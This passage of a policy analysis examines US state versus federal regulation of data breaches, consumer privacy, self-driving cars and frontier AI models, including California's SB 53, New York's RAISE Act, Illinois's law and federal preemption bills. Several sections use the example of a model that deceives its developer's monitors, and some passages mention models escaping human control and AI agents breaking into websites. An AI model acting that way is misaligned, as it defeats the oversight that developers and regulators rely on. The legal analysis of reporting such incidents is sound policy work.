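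Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no reduction in the number or size of breaches. These figures are hard to interpret because the laws make companies reveal breaches they would once have kept quiet, which could hide a real improvement. But they also found no long-term drop in the misuse of stolen data, which better disclosure explains less easily. They blame inconsistent state standards and poor public information, and suggest a national law might do better.

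Supporters of breach laws also expected companies to fear losing customers. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, looked for such losses in sales at 302 Home Depot stores around September 2014, when the public learned that hackers had taken 56 million card numbers from the chain. They compared stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the main competitor, with stores farther away, since customers near a Lowe's could switch more easily. They found no evidence of lost sales.

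The estimate for sales is too imprecise to rule out a 10% fall. The estimate for store visits is more precise and makes a drop of much more than 5% unlikely. Few customers therefore seem to have left, although a journalist had revealed this breach before the company sent any notice.

Differences between states let researchers study which kinds of breach law work best. In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2024) compared each state with a weighted mix of states that had not yet adopted the same provision. He chose the weights so that the mix matched the state's earlier trend in identity theft reports, so a later difference between the two suggests that the provision had an effect.

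| Provision in state law | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.6% |
| Notice to a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed deadline for notice | −9.3% |
| Duty also covers encrypted data if thieves can unlock it | −11.5% |
| Victims may sue | −3.4% |
| No exception for breaches the company considers low-risk | +4.9% |

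These figures are rough. The data cover only about twenty years, and many victims never report identity theft. States that adopt one strict provision may also adopt others, so the effects cannot simply be added together. But the table suggests that a state regulator makes better use of a notice than most consumers do, and that requiring notices about harmless breaches may be counterproductive.

A single national law in 2005 would have made these comparisons impossible. They are part of the value Nash saw in letting one state try a rule that others have not adopted. Kesari argues that any federal breach law should be a floor, because one that copied the basic duty every state already has would add little protection and could block further improvements. States are still changing their laws. Delaware tightened its law in 2026 to require companies to notify its Justice Department within 60 days,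 even if they have not yet confirmed which residents a breach affected.

### Consumer privacy

Congress has passed privacy laws for particular subjects, such as health and banking, but no general one. California passed the first general state privacy law in 2018. It gave people the right to find out what data a company holds about them, have it deleted and stop its sale.

Twenty such state laws are in force in December 2026. Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont passed four more this year, according to National Law Review's *Adding to the Count* (2026). The first three take effect in 2027. Vermont's becomes enforceable in January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Vermont Makes 23* (2026). Some counts are one lower because they exclude Florida, whose law has a $1 billion revenue threshold, as Codamail's *US State Privacy Laws* (2026) notes.

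Most states have copied Virginia's 2021 law instead of California's. Virginia lets people see, correct and delete their data and opt out of targeted advertising. Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) finds that this year's four laws generally follow the same approach. Business groups like the Virginia model, and Crenshaw (2026), of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, calls it the "Consensus Privacy Approach". The similarity may result as much from lobbying as from states learning from one another.

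A few states have gone much further. Maryland bans the sale of sensitive data altogether, and Minnesota requires companies to keep a detailed inventory of the data they hold, according to Mondaq's *Privacy Law Recap 2025*. States also keep amending their laws. Delaware Public Media's *Delaware updates its Personal Data Privacy Act* (2026) reports that, starting in 2027, the state's law will cover companies with data on 10,000 residents, down from 35,000. It will also treat a company's guesses about someone's health or ethnicity as sensitive data.

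The laws look most alike when states first pass them, and they diverge as states amend them. A company can follow the strictest rule everywhere to avoid running a different system for each state, but this gives strict states influence over the rest of the country.

Congress has failed to pass a national privacy law mainly because its members disagree about preemption and about whether individuals may sue. Four of six broad bills from 2021 would have displaced state privacy laws, while the other two, both from Democrats, would not have. In July 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 for the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which would have displaced most state privacy laws. Speaker Nancy Pelosi of San Francisco declined to bring it to a floor vote because it did not guarantee Californians the protections they already had. Another bill would have displaced most state laws but let individuals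 sue, and a committee canceled its vote on it in 2024 after House Republican leaders objected.

House Republicans tried again in 2026 with the SECURE Data Act. It would preempt much of state privacy law and would not let individuals sue, according to National Law Review. Each new state law gives companies another reason to want a national one, as DeShazo and Freeman's theory predicts, but it also gives that state's members of Congress something to defend. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the best time for a deal is before state laws become entrenched, and that time may already have passed.

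### What a privacy patchwork costs

The most detailed estimate of what a patchwork of state privacy laws would cost companies comes from ITIF, a think tank that wants Congress to preempt those laws. *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (Castro, Dascoli and Diebold, 2022) calculated that if all fifty states passed their own laws, out-of-state laws would cost companies $98 billion to $112 billion a year. Small businesses would bear $20 billion to $23 billion of this.

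The researchers first counted the privacy restrictions in each state's laws. They then gave each state a score, *S*, made up of its own restrictions, *R*, and a share of everyone else's:

*S* = *R* + the sum, over all other states, of (*d* × that state's restrictions)

Here *d* is another state's share of the national market in industries that use a lot of consumer data, so a rule in California gets more weight than one in South Dakota. The researchers multiplied each score by a measure of how much an industry relies on data, then compared the results with industry earnings across states and years. They concluded that each restriction reduced earnings by about 0.39%. California's law added ten restrictions, which they estimated would cost California companies $46 billion a year and companies elsewhere $32 billion.

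The formula does not measure the cost of having different laws. Suppose every state passed the same law, with ten restrictions. A company in Wyoming would get ten points for its own state's law and almost ten more for the identical laws elsewhere, because the market shares add up to one. Its calculated burden would be nearly twice that of a single national law with the same restrictions. In practice, the company could write one privacy policy and build one system for deleting data. It might still face fifty attorneys general, but that would hardly double its costs.

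The earnings comparison is also weak. It adjusts for the year, the industry and the size of each state's economy, but not for other lasting differences between states. If data-heavy companies were less profitable in strict states for some unrelated reason, that difference could look like an effect of privacy law.

Castro and colleagues checked their California figure against a 2019 report for the state's attorney general, which they said put the cost at $55 billion a year. But the report gave $55 billion as the initial cost of complying, so the agreement between the two figures is little evidence that theirs is right.

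The estimate also leaves out any benefit to consumers, such as the privacy they gain when a company can no longer sell their data without permission. The company's lost income is still counted as a cost. An equally strict national law would cause much of the same loss.

Finally, the researchers assumed that privacy laws would spread as quickly as breach laws, which they say 32 states adopted within five years. Eight years after California passed its privacy law, 24 states have one. Companies pay lawyers and engineers to deal with differences between state laws, but the estimate gives no reason to believe that those differences alone cost close to $100 billion a year.

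### Self-driving cars

The federal government regulates how companies build cars, while states license drivers and control the roads. A self-driving car falls under both powers. In September 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act without a recorded vote. A Senate committee approved a similar bill, the AV START Act, but the full Senate never voted on it.

The House bill would have stopped states from regulating the design, construction or performance of self-driving cars unless their rules were identical to federal ones. It would also have let each manufacturer sell up to 100,000 cars a year that did not meet every federal safety standard, such as cars without steering wheels. The existing limit was 2,500. Safety groups, unions and trial lawyers opposed the bills, and opposition grew after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018.

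Federal regulators would have had two years to require companies to certify that their cars were safe, but the ban on state rules would have applied without that delay. Congress would therefore have risked a period with neither state rules nor a federal certification requirement, which Nash calls regulatory-delay null preemption. Federal regulators could still have used their existing power to recall defective cars.

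States regulated self-driving cars differently after the bills failed. Arizona let companies operate with few conditions. Texas also allowed driverless cars and barred its cities from regulating them, though in 2025 it passed a law requiring state authorization. California requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment, and a second agency must approve paid rides. Fu and Phillips-Robins include self-driving car deployment among the areas where states have traditional advantages and local experiments can be useful. A taxi service can also adapt to local rules more easily than a website because its cars stay within a mapped area, but the differences matter more for trucks that cross state lines.

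While Congress stayed silent, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) used its existing powers in June 2021 to order companies to report crashes involving automated driving. It loosened some of the requirements in 2025. Companies still don't need NHTSA's approval to put a driverless car on the road if it meets federal standards.

California could act more quickly because it issued permits for driverless cars. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On October 24, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about them. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two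 days later and recalled 950 cars in November. NHTSA fined it $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete crash reports.

This episode is evidence for state permits, since California acted within about three weeks and people in other states also benefited. It doesn't show that every state needs a permit system, or that a federal agency with the same power would have been slower.

### Did the missing federal law delay safer cars?

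The Washington Examiner opinion article *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026), by Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, argues that passing the 2017 bills would have saved many lives. It cites more than 278,000 deaths on American roads from 2018 to 2024, but accepts that the bills would not have prevented all of them. As of April 2026, Congress had still not passed a national law, and members of the House were trying again.

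There is good evidence that today's driverless cars are safer than human drivers, at least for Waymo, the largest American operator. A 2025 study compared 56.7 million miles of driverless Waymo travel with estimates for human drivers on similar roads. The cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo employees wrote the study, but it relied partly on crashes that the company must report to NHTSA. It covered too few miles to show much about deaths, because human drivers have only about one fatal crash every 80 million miles. The cars still make mistakes, and in December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after cars had illegally passed stopped school buses.

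Driverless car companies grew slowly even in Arizona and Texas, where state law put little in their way. This suggests that the technology and its cost, rather than the lack of a federal law, were the main obstacles. This evidence was not available in 2017, when no American company was carrying paying passengers without a driver. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix only in October 2020.

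The bills might have helped cars with unusual designs. In 2022 GM asked NHTSA for permission to sell the Origin, a vehicle with no steering wheel. The agency had not decided by 2024, when GM dropped the Origin, citing regulatory uncertainty. But GM had asked for no more than the existing limit of 2,500 a year, so a higher limit would not by itself have produced a decision. Waymo mostly used ordinary cars that already met federal standards.

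Even a much larger fleet would have prevented few of the 278,000 deaths. If companies had put 100,000 driverless taxis on the road, each covering 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would have driven 5 billion miles a year. Human drivers would have caused about 65 deaths over that distance, at the national rate of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles. Saving all 65 people would be well worth doing, but about 40,000 a year were dying on the roads.

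Frazier and Thierer have a better case about the future. Now that self-driving cars work, a state or city that keeps them out is probably giving up a real gain in safety, and only ten cities had authorized them by April 2026. But the 2017 bills would not have removed many of those local barriers because, as Frazier and Thierer point out, the bills would have left states and cities mostly free to regulate road safety as before.

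## What rules on advanced AI are in force?

The first three states to regulate the most capable AI models have written nearly identical laws, whereas states took quite different approaches to self-driving cars. As of December 2026, only California's AI law, SB 53, is in force. New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027, although Illinois gives companies another year before its main duties begin. Congress has passed no equivalent, and federal officials rely on voluntary testing and export controls.

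All three laws apply to companies that develop frontier models. A larger and more varied group of state laws covers the use of AI, for instance to screen job applicants or chat with children. These laws generally apply however powerful the model is. Colorado passed the broadest of them, then replaced it before it took effect.

### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later training by the developer. It places extra duties on "large" frontier developers, those whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

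The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. The definition does not cover a model that causes thousands of people to lose their jobs.

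A large developer must publish a safety plan and follow it. The plan must explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it protects its models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using them internally. When the company releases a new model, it must summarize its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

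SB 53 leaves each company to decide how safe its models must be. The company sets limits in a safety plan, and it may loosen them if it publishes the new plan and its reasons within 30 days. But the state attorney general can now seek up to $1 million each time a company violates its plan. For a company just over the law's revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counts only if it results in death or injury, so a developer would not have to report that a foreign government had stolen a frontier model until somebody was hurt. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to evade monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens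 outside a test designed to provoke it.

A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but earns little does not have to publish a safety plan. It must still report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, but the fines apply only to large developers.

It is too early to tell how well SB 53 works. Incident reports are confidential, and the state's first anonymized summary is not due until 2027.

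### How New York and Illinois compare

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, which became law on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that the changes replaced much of the act with text from California's law. New York dropped an audit requirement and a test based on whether a model cost more than $100 million to train.

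The final version of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, use California's main definitions almost word for word.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York; exempts academic research at the state's colleges | Same thresholds as California |
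| **Safety plan** | Large developers publish one, follow it and review it yearly | Same, but must describe it "in detail" | Same as California, from 2028 |
| **Incident reports** | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| **Independent audit** | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |
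| **Registration** | None | Large developers, every two years | Large developers, every year |
| **Whistleblowers** | Bans retaliation against safety staff; large developers need an anonymous internal channel | No provision in the act | Same as California |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | Same as New York |
| **Start date** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety plan and audit in 2028 |

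The biggest difference is Illinois's audit requirement. Each large developer must hire an outside auditor in which it has no financial interest, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law's transparency and safety-plan requirements. The company then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and national security. An auditor could catch a company skipping tests it had promised to run, but could not require it to run better ones.

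### Can one program satisfy all three?

A company can comply with the California, New York and Illinois laws by building one program around the strictest version of each duty. All three laws require safety plans to cover the same ten topics, so a plan detailed enough for New York should also satisfy the other two states. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* likewise finds that New York and California require the same plans and model reports.

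Suppose that next spring a developer learns on a Monday morning that its model has been deceiving the company's monitors in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The developer would have 72 hours, until Thursday morning, to tell New York and Illinois, and more than a week longer to tell California. It could send all three the same report by Thursday. It would need to act before it was certain, because the 72 hours can start when it has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

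Lawyers describe the three laws differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as substantially harmonized, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as adding to an "emerging patchwork". The first description is more accurate for now because no state requires anything that another forbids, although a large developer will have to deal with several state agencies, register twice and pay for an audit.

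New York's and California's laws on advanced AI are similar now but could diverge. New York's regulator can add reporting requirements by regulation, and California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update who is covered. State privacy laws also looked most alike when they were new.

The states have also left room for a federal standard. California may accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict as SB 53. New York has a similar provision but requires copies of the reports. Illinois would let federal compliance replace compliance with its act more broadly, but only if the federal standard also requires independent audits. In all three states, a developer that chooses this option and then falls short of the federal standard violates state law, so even voluntary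 federal guidance could become binding on a developer that chooses to rely on it.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three states' laws as "essentially a national framework". According to Capitol News Illinois, state lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market but only about 20% of the population. The description is fair for published safety plans, which people in Ohio, for example, can also read. But Ohio's officials have no right to see the confidential incident reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange these reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

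New York is preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. It has opened a registration portal and created an office to run the system, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports. Large developers must register by January 1 or risk fines of $1,000 a day. They must also send the office summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, quarterly under current guidance, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act and other AI laws. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) notes that her office has encouraged AI workers to report wrongdoing, which may partly make up for the act's lack of a whistleblower section.

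### What the federal government does instead

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give its predecessor access to new models before and after release. The testing is voluntary, and the center cannot stop a company from releasing a model that shows dangerous abilities.

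In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary framework for the government to examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not require anyone to get a license. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not offer them again until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

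These federal measures are in some ways stronger than the state laws. California can fine a company for breaking its safety plan, but SB 53 doesn't let the state keep a dangerous model off the market. The Commerce Department kept two models off the market for nearly three weeks. Government testers may also find dangers that a company has missed or would rather not publish.

A company can't look up what it must do to avoid Anthropic's experience. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Companies that value good relations with the government will probably cooperate, but the next administration could drop the arrangement or use it quite differently.

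These measures give the federal government control over some releases, but they do not replace the state laws. None of them requires a developer to publish a safety plan, report an accident after release or protect an employee who raises safety concerns. Under Nash's test of whether a particular risk remains unaddressed, only the states regulate those subjects. If Congress displaced the state laws and left the federal measures as they are, the public would lose its right to see the safety plans and might not learn why the government had approved or blocked a model.

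### Colorado's law on using AI

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on discrimination by AI systems. It covered "high-risk" systems, those that play a substantial part in deciding whether someone gets a job, a loan, a home, medical care or another important service. It required reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", as Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) notes. This duty applied to both the developers of these systems and the businesses using them. Most businesses using them also had to assess their systems every year, tell people about them and offer an appeal against an unfavorable decision. The discrimination did not have to be deliberate, so a hiring program that unlawfully put older applicants at a disadvantage by accident could qualify.

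Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI act with reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect. They could not agree on a rewrite in August 2025, so they postponed the start from February to June 30, 2026. The act was the only state law that President Trump named in Executive Order 14365, his December 2025 order against state AI laws.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado in April 2026. It argued that the act violated the First Amendment by pressing the company to change what its model Grok says. The Justice Department joined the case later that month and made a different argument, based on the constitutional right to equal protection. The act told companies to guard against unintended harm to protected groups, but it made an exception for using AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The department contended that this made companies treat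 people differently by race and sex.

No court ruled on either argument, because Colorado replaced the act in May. The new law drops the annual assessments and the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. From January 1, 2027, businesses will have to tell people when an automated tool plays a significant part in an important decision. Anyone who receives an unfavorable result will be able to get an explanation, correct wrong information and ask for a human review. Ordinary civil rights laws still apply to these decisions.

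Efforts to rewrite Colorado's act began before the lawsuit, though the lawsuit may have sped them up. Polis had wanted changes since 2024, and a working group was already involved in February 2026, according to Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order* (2026). The Associated Press reported in June that other states had also moved away from broad laws on AI bias, partly because governors had vetoed them. Colorado's retreat is therefore weak evidence that courts would strike down laws like its original act.

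Most newer laws on using AI address narrower problems. New York requires companion chatbots to remind users that they are not human and to make reasonable efforts to detect signs of suicidal thoughts. A second law, which Hochul signed in October 2026, will restrict manipulative chatbot features for children starting in June 2027. Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) lists recent laws elsewhere on subjects such as AI-generated advertising and algorithmic pricing.

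States can also use laws that don't mention AI. Many have sued AI companies over harmful conversations with chatbots, generally under consumer protection laws. A few have sued, or are considering suing, over AI agents that broke into other companies' websites. Such suits can punish harm after it happens, but they don't give states regular information about what frontier developers are doing.

### Federal pressure on Utah and other states

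The three states with frontier laws all have Democratic governors, but some Republicans want similar rules. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), written for a technology industry group, describes bipartisan interest. In Utah, the Republican representative Doug Fiefia sponsored HB 286, which would have required large frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, assess risks, report certain safety incidents and protect whistleblowers.

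The bill passed a House committee in late January 2026. In February the White House sent a one-page memo calling it "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. Roll Call noted that the memo gave no legal reasons. Fiefia had already said he supported a national framework but wanted it to come from Congress, and that states should be free to protect people until Congress acted.

HB 286 did not become law. It might have failed anyway, since most bills do, but the memo probably made the bill harder for Republican legislators to support. Such pressure can leave a state without a rule, as preemption does, though Utah can still pass the bill in another year. The pressure had less effect in Illinois, whose Democratic leaders had little reason to please Trump.

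Executive Order 14365 also told the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws by March 11, 2026. Mondaq named SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws the list might include. The department did not publish the list by the deadline. States with laws on the list could together lose about $21 billion in broadband money.

Companies can sue without waiting for the government. xAI also challenged a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of the data they use to train generative AI. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend that law during the case. The ruling is a modestly good sign for SB 53, which also requires companies to publish information. But SB 53 requires a safety plan rather than a summary of training data, and another judge might rule differently on the free-speech question.

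## What would the federal AI proposals remove and replace?

Congress could end the state frontier laws without waiting for a court to rule on them, and some members have been trying to do so since May 2025. Their first proposal would have blocked state AI laws without replacing them. The most recent bill would set up a demanding federal system, but it would displace the state laws immediately, months before the federal duties began.

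Suppose the developer from the earlier example discovers on Monday, March 1, 2027, that its model has been deceiving the company's monitors, and nobody is in immediate danger. Under current state law, the developer would have to report it by March 4 in New York and Illinois and by March 16 in California. It would not have to tell any federal agency.

### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

House Republicans put the first proposal into a budget bill that the House passed by one vote on May 22, 2025. The moratorium would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that made AI easier to use, laws that treated AI like any other technology, and laws with criminal penalties. A state could still have prosecuted someone for using a chatbot to commit fraud, but it could not have enforced Colorado's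 original act or a frontier law like California's. The moratorium imposed no safety duties on developers, so it would have given federal officials nothing to enforce.

Senate rules restrict budget bills mostly to taxes and spending, so Senate Republicans turned the moratorium into a funding condition. A state that wanted a share of $500 million in new broadband money would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws. It could have kept enforcing them by refusing the money, although critics feared that older broadband grants would be at risk too. In late June, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws on subjects such as child safety. Blackburn abandoned the compromise a day later. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*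 (2026) recounts.

If the House version had become law with the rest of the bill on July 4, 2025, the developer in the example would not have had to report the deception to anyone. The same would have applied to any such incident until July 2035, unless Congress acted sooner. A state might have avoided the ban by making failure to report a crime, since the House version exempted criminal laws. Under the Senate version, New York could have kept its reporting rule if it gave up the money.

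### The defense bill and the White House framework

Republican leaders next tried to attach preemption to the defense bill, which attracts unrelated provisions because Congress passes one every year. They gave up in early December 2025. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) counts this as the second failed attempt. The leaders never put a text to a vote, so there is no settled list of the state laws the proposal would have displaced or the federal duties, if any, it would have created.

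On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI development or penalizing developers for other people's misuse of their models. States would keep their general laws, their protections for children and control over their own use of AI. The White House opposed creating a new federal AI regulator. The privacy group EPIC called the framework "light on protection", according to Broadband Breakfast.

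The framework is a set of recommendations, so it has no start date, penalties or sunset. It does not propose a duty to report safety incidents. If Congress enacted it as written, the developer would not have to report the deception to any government, and this gap would have no end date.

### The Great American AI Act draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft. For three years, the draft would have displaced state laws on how companies develop AI models but left states free to regulate how people use them. Tech Times reported that, according to Trahan's office, it would displace California's law on training-data summaries and parts of the state's law on labeling AI-generated content. The office described the three states' frontier laws as "federalized".

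The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have imposed substantial federal duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have had one year to publish a safety plan, and they would have had to hire a federally licensed organization to audit them twice a year. Unlike Illinois's auditors, these auditors would have judged whether the company's safety measures were good enough. The U.S. attorney general could have sought up to $1 million for each day of a violation, and state attorneys general could also have sued if they opted in to receive reports.

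The deception probably counted as a failure of the model's safety measures, so the developer would have had 15 days to report it to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing center. The report would have gone through a confidential channel that the center had 180 days to create. If the president had signed the draft on January 4, 2027, and the freeze on state laws had begun that day, the channel might not have opened until July 3. On March 1, no state could have demanded a report, and the developer might have had no way to file the federal one.

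Even the 180-day deadline for opening the channel was optimistic. The Commerce Department would have had 60 days under the new law to establish the center and another three months to appoint a director, so a director appointed on the last permitted day would have had about a month to open the channel. Under a separate rule that applied from the start, developers would have had to tell law enforcement within 24 hours about any incident that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

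The reporting duty and the freeze on state laws would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. California could then have resumed enforcing its law in January 2030, since a preempted state law generally stays on the books. The matching dates would have avoided a second gap. But Congress had repeatedly renewed its ban on internet access taxes, and a later Congress might still have renewed the freeze while letting the federal duties lapse.

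On June 16, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They predicted that technology companies would use it to challenge other state laws in court. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", as Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* reports. The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills.

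### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier safety part on July 23 as H.R. 9925, without the three-year limit. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no expiry date for either the preemption or the federal duties, so both would last until Congress changed the law. People still attribute the limit to this bill. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose frontier bill the White House opposed, criticized the FRONTIER Act's preemption at a panel on December 1 by saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection applies more strongly to preemption with no time limit.

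The bill sorts companies by what they have earned and spent over the previous three years.

| Developer | Main federal duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report safety incidents | Model reports at enactment; incident reports once a channel opens, due within 180 days |
| Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety plan; register; hire an auditor every year | One year after enactment |
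| Very large: revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Have a licensed organization judge whether safety measures are adequate, at least every six months | One year after the first organization with room for a client gets a license |

The spending test would reach some start-ups that California's $500 million revenue test misses. The U.S. attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. State attorneys general who opt in could also sue and would receive the confidential incident reports. But they would opt in under rules written by a new Commerce Department official, the under secretary for AI security. The bill says only that this official "may" write the rules and sets no deadline, so an official who didn't want to write them could keep the states out.

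The Commerce Department would also gain a power that no state frontier law provides. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary could suspend its development or use for 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 days, subject to court review. Federal officials would have no other way to restrict a model because of such a risk. This would limit actions like the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026, though officials could still use export controls if they gave a different reason.

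The bill would give the developer in the example 72 hours to report the deception, as New York does. Like the June draft, though, it could leave a gap, because the ban on state reporting rules would begin at enactment and the under secretary would have 180 days to open the federal channel. If the president signed the bill on January 4, 2027, the developer might have no duty to report on March 1. The bill does not specify whether the developer would have to report the incident once the channel opened, so the government might never learn of it.

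Nash calls this "regulatory-delay null preemption." It would last a year for safety plans, and for incident reports it would last up to six months, or longer if the under secretary missed the deadline. The gap for safety plans is probably the smaller problem, because companies have already published plans for California and would soon need them again. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, asked Congress not to displace state laws until the federal replacements are ready, according to a statement on Capitol Releases.

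### What Section 9(b) means

Under Section 9(b), no state or locality may "adopt or enforce" certain rules, so the section can reach existing laws as well as future ones. A similar order to the states raised a constitutional problem in *Murphy*, the sports-betting case. But this bill also regulates private companies in detail, so it should be valid even under the stronger reading of that decision.

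The ban covers any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement". The Supreme Court has sometimes read "requirement" in other statutes to include duties that courts impose through lawsuits. A developer sued for negligence might therefore argue that Section 9(b) protects it. This argument would probably fail, because Section 9(c) preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers.

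The phrase "new substantive obligations" is the hardest to interpret. California's law has been in force since January 2026, so a court could decide that its obligations aren't new and leave them standing. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) suggests the opposite by naming the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, but a textualist judge might give that summary little weight. "Substantive" is also unclear. A state might argue that asking for a copy of a federal report is only procedural.

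The obligations must concern developer disclosure, outside audits, or incident reporting, and must be connected with catastrophic risk. This would displace most of the three states' frontier laws, including the registration rules in New York and Illinois. California's law on training-data summaries, which the June draft would have displaced, would probably survive because it isn't about catastrophic risk. The whistleblower protections in California and Illinois would probably survive too, which matters because the FRONTIER Act, unlike the June draft, has none of its own.

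A state law that directly requires a safeguard, such as the ability to shut down a model, is also outside the three subjects. Section 9(b) would therefore stop California from asking a company how it manages a danger, but might let California order the company to reduce that danger. Courts could still find that such an order conflicts with the federal system.

Section 9(c) preserves state rules on how businesses use AI, unless those rules regulate how developers build or release models. It also preserves laws that protect minors from AI and rules for the state's own purchases. Colorado's new law on automated decisions would largely survive, as would most state laws on children's chatbots. A state could also refuse to buy AI from a company that would not share its incident reports.

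### Gaps that would not close

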